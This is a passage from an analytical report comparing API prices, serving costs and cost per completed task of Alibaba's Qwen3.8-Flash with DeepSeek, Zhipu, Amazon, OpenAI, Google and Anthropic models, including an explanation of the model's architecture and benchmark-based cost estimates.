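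Peak hours also made up only 35 of the week's 168 hours once DeepSeek had exempted weekends. A customer who ran the 90% job evenly around the clock would have paid DeepSeek an average of 0.51 yuan, and Alibaba's price was 60% of that. A Chinese company whose staff use the model during office hours would send most of its requests at peak, so DeepSeek's peak price is the fairer comparison.

So the claim was accurate for two of the three prices and best fit short office jobs with little repeated text. 紫牛新闻 listed coding agents and long tasks among the model's strengths, but the saving was smallest for that kind of work.

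### The same job at US prices

US providers' prices span a much wider range than those of these Chinese Flash models. The most expensive US models include OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of 21 November, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic charges the same for its flagship Claude model, but half as much for cached input, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

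*Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 10 November that Carbon's introductory price was lower than the prices of both Claude Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. That price ended on 30 November. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new prices as $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Anthropic charges the same for Opus 5.5, so of the two Claude models, only Fable still costs more than Google's most capable models.

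At the other end of the range, OpenAI and Anthropic have converged on the same prices for their cheap models. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, costs $0.10 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cached input. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the same three prices for Claude Haiku 5.5 on 22 November, for requests of up to 100,000 tokens. Google's cheapest input price in November was also $0.10, for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). A price tracker, AI Cost Lab's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite*, lists that model's output at $0.40 and cached input at $0.01.

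Amazon's Ergo falls in between. Amazon charges $1 for input and $3 for output on Bedrock, its platform for hosted models, according to the company announcement reported in 钛媒体's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026). ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) also lists a cached price of $0.03. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) described Ergo's release on 1 December as Amazon joining the race to offer businesses far cheaper AI.

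The table converts prices at 6.82 yuan to the dollar. DeepSeek publishes its prices in both currencies, and the dollar list it had online on 8 September implies that rate. For instance, V4-Flash output cost 4.5 yuan or $0.66 off-peak. The table shows the most recent list prices in dollars per million tokens, then the bill for the 90% job in both currencies.

| Model | Price as of | Input | Output | Cached input | Bill, dollars | Bill, yuan |
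|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | November | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | November | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | 22 November | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 27 November | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 2 November | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.32 |
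| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 27 August | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 2 November | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.006 | 0.093 | 0.64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 3 December | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 0.277 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 December | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 1.58 | 10.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 November | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 15.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 21 November | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 | 2.98 | 20.32 |
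| GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 November | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 | 3.16 | 21.55 |

For this job, the three US flagships cost 35 to 71 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash, while the cheapest US models cost about the same or slightly less.

The order of the cheapest few models depends on the exchange rate and on caching charges. Luna and Haiku cost 2% less than Qwen3.8-Flash in the table, but they would cost 5% more at 7.29 yuan to the dollar, the rate Alibaba seems to use for its overseas prices. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 25% extra for new input that they cache for later requests, and an agent needs nearly all of its input cached. That would raise the Luna and Haiku bills to 0.32 yuan each. Alibaba adds no such charge for automatic caching, but it doesn't guarantee automatic cache hits.

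Qwen3.8-Flash has a much clearer price advantage on long requests. Anthropic multiplies all its Haiku 5.5 prices by five once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI also charges more for long requests on Luna. If every request in the job were long enough to trigger the higher prices, the bill would be 1.50 yuan on Haiku, 0.51 yuan on Luna and still 0.31 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash. The 19-request agent described above only just qualifies for Haiku's lower prices.

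The price also depends on where the requests are processed. Anthropic charges 10% more to process requests only in the United States, and OpenAI adds the same surcharge for regional processing, so the job costs 4.8 cents on Haiku or Luna. At Alibaba's dollar prices for its US scope, the same job costs 5.3 cents on Qwen3.8-Flash. The US models are therefore about 9% cheaper for an American company that wants its requests processed only in the United States.

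The job costs six times as much on Ergo as on Qwen3.8-Flash. Amazon is promoting Ergo as cheap, and it is cheap compared with the US flagships. The job costs less than a fifth of what it does on Gemini 4 Carbon and less than a tenth of what it does on Astra or Fable. Ergo isn't a close substitute for Qwen3.8-Flash, because it is a much larger model, with 55 billion active parameters compared with 6 billion. Io Net sells Ergo for the same $1 and $3 as Amazon but charges $0.08 for cached input, according to ModelIndex.ai, and that higher cached price makes the job 16% more expensive there.

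### Three percent of Claude's price

Alibaba also said Qwen3.8-Flash launched at 3% of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, according to 紫牛新闻. Anthropic charges $5 for input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input, or about 34, 171 and 3.4 yuan. Alibaba's launch prices were 2.9%, 1.8% and 2.9% of those, so any mix of tokens would cost less than 3% of what Anthropic charges. The bill for the 90% job was 2.3% of Anthropic's at launch and 2.0% after the cut.

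This claim is therefore more accurate than the one about DeepSeek, and for output it even understates the difference. The next day, 财联社 reported the price as less than one fortieth of Opus 4.6's. That is correct for input and output, but cached input costs about one thirty-fourth as much as Opus 4.6's.

智东西 made a similar comparison for Zhipu, putting the price of GLM-5.3-Flash at one fortieth of the price of Opus 4.8, which has the same list prices as Opus 4.6. That ratio is also right for input and output, but Zhipu's list price for cached input is about one fifteenth of Anthropic's. The 90% job therefore costs one thirty-fifth as much on GLM-5.3-Flash as on Opus, and the 98% job one twenty-fifth as much.

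Comparing Qwen3.8-Flash with the older Opus 4.6 helped Alibaba on quality, since 紫牛新闻 described its model as better than Opus 4.6 but only close to Opus 4.8. The choice didn't make Qwen3.8-Flash look cheaper, because Anthropic charges the same per token for both Opus models. If Alibaba's tests are a good guide, a customer using Opus 4.6 could get similar results for about 2% of the cost.

But this comparison is weak evidence of whether Chinese models are cheaper than American ones, because it compares a Chinese budget model with an expensive American one. DeepSeek and Zhipu could make much the same claim, and so now could OpenAI and Anthropic, whose GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 cost 2.0% of what Opus 4.6 costs for the 90% job.

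The fairer comparison is with the cheap US models on sale in late August. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input, $1.20 for output and $0.02 for cached input from 30 July. Google charged $0.30, $2.50 and $0.03 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in August. Anthropic's newest Haiku was still version 4.5, which the 4 October version of the company's *Pricing* lists at $1, $5 and $0.10. The table shows the cost of the 90% job at these prices, and Qwen3.8-Flash's reduced price as a share of each bill.

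| Model | Bill, dollars | Bill, yuan | Qwen3.8-Flash as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.098 | 0.67 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.182 | 1.24 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.440 | 3.00 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.200 | 15.00 | 2% |

In August, these three budget models cost 2 to 10 times as much as Alibaba's, not the 33 times that "3%" implies. Even that may overstate Alibaba's lead. If Google was already charging its November prices for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an American model was already cheaper than Qwen3.8-Flash on the day Qwen3.8-Flash launched.

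By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had closed the price gap with Alibaba, whose price had not changed. Haiku 5.5 cost a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5. The 90% job cost $0.49 on GPT-5.6 Luna before 30 July and $0.044 on GPT-6 Luna by November. Prices for cheap models were therefore falling at least as fast in the United States as in China, where DeepSeek raised its prices during the same period.

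OpenAI also takes 30% off Luna's token prices for eligible background jobs if customers give it up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if they give it up to eight. Alibaba takes 50% off batch jobs, but customers can't combine that discount with cached prices. The 90% job would cost 0.47 yuan as an uncached batch on Qwen3.8-Flash, about 50% more than the ordinary cached bill. It would cost 0.18 yuan on Luna with the 40% discount, if that discount also applies to cached input.

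### Tokenizers, reasoning and quality

All of these bills assume that every model uses the same number of tokens for the job, which is unlikely. Each provider has its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, so the same document can produce more tokens with one provider than with another. Anthropic estimates that the tokenizer in Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than its predecessor. Haiku 5.5's price per token is 90% below Haiku 4.5's, so the saving on a given text is about 87% once the extra tokens are counted.

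The effect on the agent job could be larger. If Alibaba's tokenizer produces about as many tokens as Anthropic's old one, the same text would come to 1.3 million input tokens on Haiku 5.5. The last five of the 19 requests would exceed 100,000 tokens and cost five times as much per token. The Haiku bill would rise from 0.30 to 0.87 yuan, nearly three times the cost on Qwen3.8-Flash. Opus 4.6 still uses the old tokenizer, so this does not strengthen Alibaba's 3% claim. Qwen3.8-Flash would look even cheaper compared with Opus 4.8.

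Reasoning can change the ranking just as easily. Google and Alibaba both charge the output price for the tokens a model generates while thinking. OpenAI charges the same price per token at every reasoning level, so a higher level makes a job more expensive only because the model generates more tokens. Output accounts for 44% of the Qwen3.8-Flash bill for the 90% job and 57% of the Luna bill. If Qwen3.8-Flash had needed 85% more output than V4-Flash to do the same work in August, the two would have cost the same off-peak.

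A model that makes more mistakes may also need more attempts, or more work from the person checking the result. Amazon's figures for Ergo suggest how much these differences can offset a low price. Ergo costs about 70% less than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for output and about 50% less for input. But on its own software engineering tests, Amazon (2026) measured an average cost per task of $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi, a difference of only about 10%.

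## What the model's design and outside hosts reveal about its cost

Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Flash is priced low because its new architecture is cheaper to run. Outsiders can check part of this explanation, because Alibaba published a technical report on the design, and anyone with suitable chips can run the open weights of Flash-Next and measure the cost of serving a request.

### How the design saves computing

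A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash has 48. Each layer first gathers information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes the result with a large set of learned parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team made both steps cheaper to run.

For the processing step, the model uses a mixture of experts. Each layer has 512 experts, but a token passes through only 10 of them, plus one that all tokens share, according to the model card that Unsloth copied, so only 6 billion of the 125 billion main parameters are active for each token. At the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 12 billion operations, compared with 34 billion on Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 17 billion active parameters. The chips still have to hold all 125 billion parameters in memory, since the next token may need different experts.

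Attention normally compares each new token with every earlier one, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much computation to read. Flash-Next avoids this in 36 of its layers by using a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so the computation per token is the same after a million tokens as after a thousand. For each new token, the layer slightly fades the summary's old contents, checks what it already holds for similar tokens, and adds only the difference between that and the new information.

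A fixed-size summary loses detail, so every fourth layer looks back at individual tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this method Qwen Sparse Attention. It groups earlier tokens into blocks of four, and a small indexer scores each block for relevance. The layer then reads only the 512 highest-scoring blocks and any tokens in the latest, unfinished block. LMSYS puts the total at no more than 2,051 tokens. That is about 0.2% of a million-token context, although the indexer still has to scan 250,000 blocks to select them.

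The N-gram table adds another 51 billion parameters but almost no arithmetic. The software takes the current token with the one or two before it, looks up stored entries for those short sequences, and feeds them into the model's second layer. Each token needs only 16 rows, so the table can sit in the server's ordinary memory instead of on the chips. When LMSYS moved it there in a test on Nvidia H200 chips, throughput barely changed, and the weights took up 60 GiB per chip instead of 84, which left room for 79% more stored context.

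One change makes serving slightly more expensive. Flash-Next carries four parallel streams of information between its layers instead of one, which makes training more stable but requires moving more data. Qiu and colleagues halved that traffic by storing the streams at lower precision.

Alibaba's flat price fits this design well because the new attention saves the most on long contexts. Sparse attention is faster than ordinary attention only at about 64,000 tokens or more, so customers who send short requests gain nothing from the sparse layers.

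### Training cost and serving speed

Alibaba Cloud said at launch that it had trained Qwen3.8-Flash with a ninth of the resources that Qwen3.7-Plus required, cutting the cost of training by nearly 90%. According to the technical report, the new model has about a third as many active parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens, so its training took roughly a ninth of the computation. Training on fewer tokens therefore contributed about as much to the saving as using fewer active parameters did.

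This figure covers the initial training of the base model but excludes later training, failed experiments and salaries. It implies the same saving in money only if the chips were equally efficient in both runs.

Alibaba also pays for training only once, however many requests it later serves. If training costs less, Alibaba has less to recover from customers, but an extra request loses money only if its price is below the cost of serving it. An outside company that hosts the open weights pays nothing for training.

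The launch claim about speed relates more closely to the cost of serving the model. Alibaba Cloud said the model could be more than eight times faster on million-token inputs that come mostly from the cache, but it didn't say faster than what. Qiu and colleagues measured sparse attention as 7.6 times faster than ordinary attention when reading inputs of that length, and 4.9 times faster when generating output. Those figures cover only the attention module, and sparse attention doesn't speed up the rest of the model, so the overall gain from it must be smaller. The launch claim probably compares Qwen3.8-Flash with an older, larger model, in which case having fewer active parameters would also contribute to the speedup.

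Qwen3.7-Flash doesn't appear in either claim. A saving over Qwen3.7-Plus doesn't explain why Alibaba charges more for short inputs on Qwen3.8-Flash than on its previous Flash model.

### Active parameters and output prices

If computing determined the price, models with more active parameters would cost more per output token. To test this, the table compares list prices in yuan per million tokens. The DeepSeek figures for V4-Flash come from Unsloth's copy of the model card, and those for V4.1 Flash come from 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. V4.1 Flash activates 8 billion parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output.

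| Model and price | Active parameters for output | Output price | Price per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, from 27 August | 6 billion | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, until 16 August | 13 billion | 2 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak from 17 August | 13 billion | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price in August | 18 billion | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 16 billion | 4 | 0.25 |

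Price is a poor guide to how much computing a model uses. GLM-5.3-Flash has three times as many active parameters as Qwen3.8-Flash but costs only 4% more. If Alibaba charged the same price per active parameter as Zhipu, Qwen3.8-Flash's output would cost 0.93 yuan instead of 2.7. DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's price in August without changing its number of active parameters.

The number of active parameters is only a rough guide to cost because it leaves out memory. Yotta Labs (2026), a GPU computing vendor, found that GLM-5.3-Flash had the cheaper API but DeepSeek V4-Flash was cheaper to host, because it runs on two H200 chips while GLM-5.3-Flash needs a full server. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that Flash-Next's N-gram table adds to memory use rather than arithmetic.

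Stored context also takes memory, and Qwen's model needs far more of it than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Only 12 of the Qwen model's 48 layers keep data for every earlier token, but they still store about 25 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, based on the dimensions on the model card. DeepSeek's model needs about 890 bytes, according to 腾讯科技. A million tokens of context therefore take up about 25 gigabytes on Qwen's model and less than one on DeepSeek's. That may be why DeepSeek can charge a fifth of Alibaba's price for cached input.

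The rest of the difference between computing and price could come from cheaper chips, fuller use of the chips, a larger profit margin or a subsidy. A price list doesn't show which of these apply.

### What outside hosts charge

Open weights make it possible to test whether Alibaba is subsidizing the model's price. If a company without a business the size of Alibaba's behind it can sell the same model at the same price, Alibaba probably isn't losing money on each request.

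Some low prices for Flash-Next fail this test because they are Alibaba's own. Vercel's *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next* listed the model on 31 August at $0.12 for input and $0.40 for output, below the $0.16 and $0.47 it listed for the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash. But Vercel forwards the requests to Alibaba, which serves them. The reseller Concentrate probably does the same with Qwen3.8-Flash, since its price matches Alibaba's for the Global scope.

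Rival Flash models provide better evidence. Doubleword runs open-weight models trained by other companies. The table compares the rates in its *Models & Pricing* with the developers' own, in dollars per million tokens of input and output. Zhipu's prices are the dollar figures Yotta Labs reported, and the other developers' prices are converted from their 2 November yuan prices at 6.82 yuan to the dollar.

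| Model | Developer's own price | Doubleword, immediate | Doubleword, within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.15 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.15 / 0.59 off-peak, 0.29 / 1.17 peak | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.30 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.91 / 9.97 | 2.00 / 10.00 | 1.00 / 5.00 |

Doubleword charges the same price at all hours, so during DeepSeek's peak it sells DeepSeek's model for about half of DeepSeek's price. Customers who can wait a day pay about half of DeepSeek's off-peak price. But Doubleword charges $0.01 for cached input, roughly three times DeepSeek's off-peak rate. The agent job with 90% cached input would cost 5.4 cents at Doubleword, compared with 4.7 cents at DeepSeek off-peak and 9.3 cents at peak.

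Doubleword has no obvious reason to sell several models at a loss for long, which suggests that prices at this level can cover the cost of serving. Qwen3.8-Flash is priced slightly below both rival Flash models but has fewer active parameters, so its price may also cover its serving cost.

But this is not proof, because a young hosting company may accept losses to win customers or sell capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Doubleword's immediate prices are also so close to the developers' that it seems to have copied them instead of basing them on its own costs. Its price for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Qwen model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, supports this suspicion. Doubleword charges $3.00 for output, six times as much as for GLM-5.3-Flash, although Qwen3.8-27B has only one and a half times as many active parameters.

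### What the model costs to serve

SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* gives more direct evidence. The firm runs open-weight models on various chips and divides the chips' hourly cost to a large cloud company that owns them by the number of tokens they process per hour. To simulate realistic traffic, it replays coding sessions recorded with permission from Claude Code users. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* reports a median request of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and includes an example session in which 92.6% of the input comes from the cache.

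At Alibaba's prices, a median request with that cache share would cost 0.023 yuan, or 0.16 yuan (2.3 cents) per million tokens of all kinds. The table compares this revenue with the cost of serving Flash-Next. The figures for the two older chips come from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B*, and SemiAnalysis tested the B300 in the same way. The cost ranges cover different output speeds per user.

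| Nvidia chip | Chip cost per hour | Serving cost per million tokens | Cost as a share of Alibaba's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | $0.065 to $0.066 | about 280% |
| H200 | $1.22 | $0.021 to $0.025 | 90% to 107% |
| B300 | $2.26 | $0.008 to $0.012 | 34% to 51% |
| GB300 | not listed | $0.004 | 17% |

This comparison depends on which tokens SemiAnalysis counts. Its listed costs must cover input tokens, most of them cached, as well as output tokens, although it describes the costs as normalized by output tokens. On the H100, about 11 sessions each receive 44 output tokens a second, for a total of 1.7 million an hour. Even if a single chip at $1.17 an hour did all that work, a million output tokens would cost $0.67, ten times the listed figure.

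On this estimate, Alibaba would lose money on coding agents with H100 chips, roughly break even with H200s and earn a healthy margin with B300s. At a higher cache share of 97%, its revenue would fall to 1.9 cents per million tokens, and it would lose money with H200s too.

The H100 and H200 cost almost the same per hour, but the H200 serves this model for about a third of the cost, probably because of its memory. The H200 moves 4.8 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35 on the H100, according to the newsletter Tech Buzz China Insider, and it has room for more stored context. The chips a provider can buy may therefore affect the cost of serving this model more than the number of active parameters does.

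Software also affects the cost of serving a model. On the same GB300 chip, the cost of serving Flash-Next fell by 57% in about a month. Alibaba has had longer than anyone to tune its own model, so its costs may be lower than these tests show on the same hardware.

Alibaba Cloud didn't name the chips behind Qwen3.8-Flash in its launch text. SemiAnalysis tests Nvidia and AMD chips, but not the Chinese chips that Alibaba's competitors use. Zhipu has said it served GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips. If so, a provider can offer output at 2.8 yuan without relying on Nvidia, although the statement doesn't show whether Zhipu covered its costs. DeepSeek has tied a further large price cut for V4-Pro to the supply of Huawei's Ascend 950 systems, according to Tech Buzz China Insider.

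All these costs also assume that the chips are busy. A chip costs the same per hour whether or not anyone is using it, so the cost per token doubles if customers use only half its capacity.

### DeepSeek's $38 an hour

On 20 October, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, and published figures from its own machines. A single cluster processes 155 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash traffic a day and brings in $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to DeepSeek's technical report as quoted by 刘 (2026), *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*.

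The $38 is the number of tokens processed multiplied by the public API price, as 腾讯科技 explains. DeepSeek has not necessarily received that amount. DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips the cluster uses, what they cost or how much of the traffic comes from paying customers.

The SemiAnalysis tests suggest that the figure is plausible. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving V4.1 Flash on a B300 at $0.001 per million tokens. To reach that, a chip that costs $2.26 an hour would have to process about 2.3 billion tokens an hour. Those tokens would bring in about $35 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, assuming the same mix of cached input, new input and output as in the replayed sessions. Because SemiAnalysis rounds the cost so coarsely, the revenue could be anywhere between $23 and $70.

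龙 reports in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* that an investment researcher who posts on X as Zephyr estimated DeepSeek's gross margin on serving at 84.2% to 96.1%. Zephyr assumed that a chip costs between $1.50 and $6 an hour and subtracted that from the $38. 龙 cautions that a real margin would also depend on storage, networking, energy and maintenance.

Storage is a substantial cost for DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (卜, 2026), the company keeps cached context for three days for agents and seven days for chatbot users, in a store of about 100 pebibytes. Keeping it this long makes it more likely that a returning request can reuse its earlier context instead of recomputing it.

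The chatbot traffic also makes the margin estimate less reliable, because people can use DeepSeek's chatbot for free. If half the tokens brought in no money, revenue would be $19 an hour, and the margin at a chip cost of $6 would fall from 84% to a still comfortable 68%.

Alibaba can't count on the same margin. In the replayed coding sessions, Flash-Next costs about four times as much to serve on a GB300 as V4.1 Flash does, despite having fewer active parameters. On a B300, the same traffic would bring in roughly $6 an hour at Alibaba's prices. That covers the chip's cost of $2.26 an hour, but only if customers keep it busy at least 40% of the time.

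## What a completed task costs

A low price per token saves money only if the model finishes the task without using too many tokens. The provider charges for any tokens the model uses to reason at length, reread its context more often than a rival, or start again after a failure. The day after launch, 财联社 argued that the real strength of Qwen3.8-Flash was its low total cost per task, including waiting time and repeated calls after failures. Independent measurements since then only partly support that argument.

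### The cost of failed attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and the customer retries until it works. There is always a first attempt. A second follows with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. If the attempts are independent, these add up to an average of 1/p attempts, so

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

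A model that costs 0.10 yuan per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 0.20 yuan per completed task. One that costs 0.16 yuan per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about 0.18 yuan per completed task. The second model is 60% more expensive per attempt but 11% cheaper per completed task.

In practice, failures are often not independent. A model that can't do a task will probably fail at it again, and the customer pays for every attempt and still has no result. The customer also has to check each result. If that takes 5 yuan worth of a person's time per attempt, the two costs per success become 10.20 and 5.73 yuan, and the API price hardly matters. The API price matters most where software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests.

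### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives every model the same set of tests and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. In the autumn of 2026 the set had ten tests. Some were long office or coding tasks that the model worked through as an agent, and others were questions about science or general knowledge.

For each test, Artificial Analysis adds up the provider's charges for new input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers, then divides the total by the number of tasks, according to its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The cost per task is the average of these figures, weighted by each test's share of the index. The number of tasks includes failed ones, so a model that fails often can still have a low cost per task.

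The table compares two Chinese Flash models with the more expensive Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5. The Qwen and Claude figures are from *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, the September DeepSeek figures from *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* and the Kimi figures from *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, all by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens for the whole index | Output tokens per second |
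|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | $0.37 | 245 million | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | 39 | $0.27 | 253 million | 209 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 45 | $0.26 | 210 million | 230 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 32 | $1.79 | 89 million | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | $2.11 | 150 million | 77 |

The Qwen and Claude results are from version 4.3 of the index and the others are from version 4.3.2, but this makes little difference. DeepSeek's September model scored 40 on the earlier version, also at $0.27 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. Grok 4.5, from the US company SpaceXAI, scored 39 at $1.04. Artificial Analysis tested the open-weight Flash-Next instead of the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash, but it used the prices Alibaba charges for the hosted model in its more expensive regions.

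Qwen's model scored higher than Sonnet 5 at about a fifth of the cost. The difference in token prices is much larger. Artificial Analysis also publishes an average price per million tokens, based on a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. By that measure, Qwen's tokens cost $0.09 and Sonnet's cost $1.54, about 17 times as much.

Qwen's average token price was less than half of DeepSeek's, yet its cost per task was 37% higher. Artificial Analysis calculated DeepSeek's cost at peak prices. Off-peak prices are half as high, which would lower DeepSeek's cost per task to about 13.5 cents and make Qwen's 2.7 times as high. At Alibaba's lower Global prices, Qwen's cost per task would fall to between 29 and 34 cents, still more than DeepSeek's at peak prices.

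### Why Qwen's bill was higher

Long reasoning explains little of the cost difference. Qwen's model generated 108,000 output tokens per task, including 72,000 for reasoning, while DeepSeek's generated 89,000, including 63,000 for reasoning. At $0.47 per million tokens, output accounted for 5 of the 37 cents that each task cost with Qwen's model. If it had generated as few tokens as DeepSeek's, each task would have cost only 1 cent less.

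The other 32 cents went on input, compared with about 16 cents for DeepSeek. As usual with agents, most of this input probably came from the cache, for which Alibaba charges 1.6 cents per million tokens overseas and DeepSeek charges 0.6 cents at peak times. Both costs are consistent with each model reading about 18 million tokens per task, 99% of them cached. Fewer cache hits or more steps by Qwen could also explain the difference.

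DeepSeek (2026) designed V4.1 Flash with this cost in mind. At launch, it said that cache-hit charges often make up a large share of what agents cost, and that the new model's stored context needed a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that its predecessor's did. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the older V4-Flash's cost per task about 60% below that of GPT-5.6 Luna, mainly because DeepSeek discounted cached input by 98%.

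The full index cost less to run on Qwen's model ($363) than on DeepSeek's at peak prices ($477). A test with many short questions counts for more in this total than in the weighted average per task. Short questions involve little cached input, so Alibaba's lower prices for new input and output have more effect. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek's model would be cheaper than Qwen's, at about $239.

Qwen's model was also slow. Artificial Analysis estimated that it took 24 minutes to generate the output for an average task, compared with 5 minutes for DeepSeek's model and 7 for Sonnet 5. That matters little for work that runs overnight, but a developer waiting for a fix may prefer to pay more for a faster model. The speed also depends on how Alibaba runs the model, since a provider can serve more users per chip by generating each user's tokens more slowly.

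### GLM and the US models in August

Artificial Analysis tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash on its launch day, 26 August, with an older version of the index. The model scored 57 at $0.09 per task, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GLM-5.3-Flash scores 57 on the intelligence index* (2026). On 7 September, Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test with one on automating business software and upgraded the coding test, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Scores and costs from before and after that date are not comparable, so these figures do not show that GLM-5.3-Flash was 17 points better than Qwen's model or cost a quarter as much.

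The two models may have been about equally capable. LLMBase's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* gives Qwen's model an intelligence score of 55.8 without naming the test. If that score is from the August index, Qwen's model was about one point behind Zhipu's.

The August results do allow a comparison between GLM-5.3-Flash and US models. The figures below for V4-Flash, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 come from The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. Those for Google's model and GPT-5.6 Terra come from Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

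| Model | Cost per task, August or early September |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, before its price increase | $0.03 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum effort | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 |

The Next Web's figures are averages per task, although it describes them as the cost of the whole set of tests. Running the whole set costs hundreds of dollars even on a cheap model.

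Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59, only two points more than GLM-5.3-Flash, but cost more than six times as much per task. A customer who didn't need those two points could save a lot that month by using a Chinese model. DeepSeek's figure of 3 cents was already out of date, however, because the price increase of 17 August would have raised it to 4.5–7.5 cents off-peak and 9–15 cents at peak, depending on the mix of tokens. Zhipu's model was therefore no more expensive than DeepSeek's during office hours.

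Even results for the same model can differ widely. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 per task, just over half the August figure. A different reasoning setting or index version is the more likely cause, since OpenAI hadn't doubled its price.

### When the price and the bill move separately

DeepSeek's October update to V4.1 Flash left token prices unchanged. The new version used 17% fewer output tokens to complete the index, but its cost per task fell only from $0.27 to $0.26. Output had made up about 40% of the September cost, so that reduction could save about 2 cents at most, and the cost of input may have risen slightly.

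Customers gained mainly from a better model, whose score rose from 39 to 45. If the score is treated as a rough success rate, the cost per success would have fallen by about a sixth, from 69 to 58 cents, which a price list wouldn't show. The index mixes different kinds of test, so it isn't really a success rate, but the direction is probably right.

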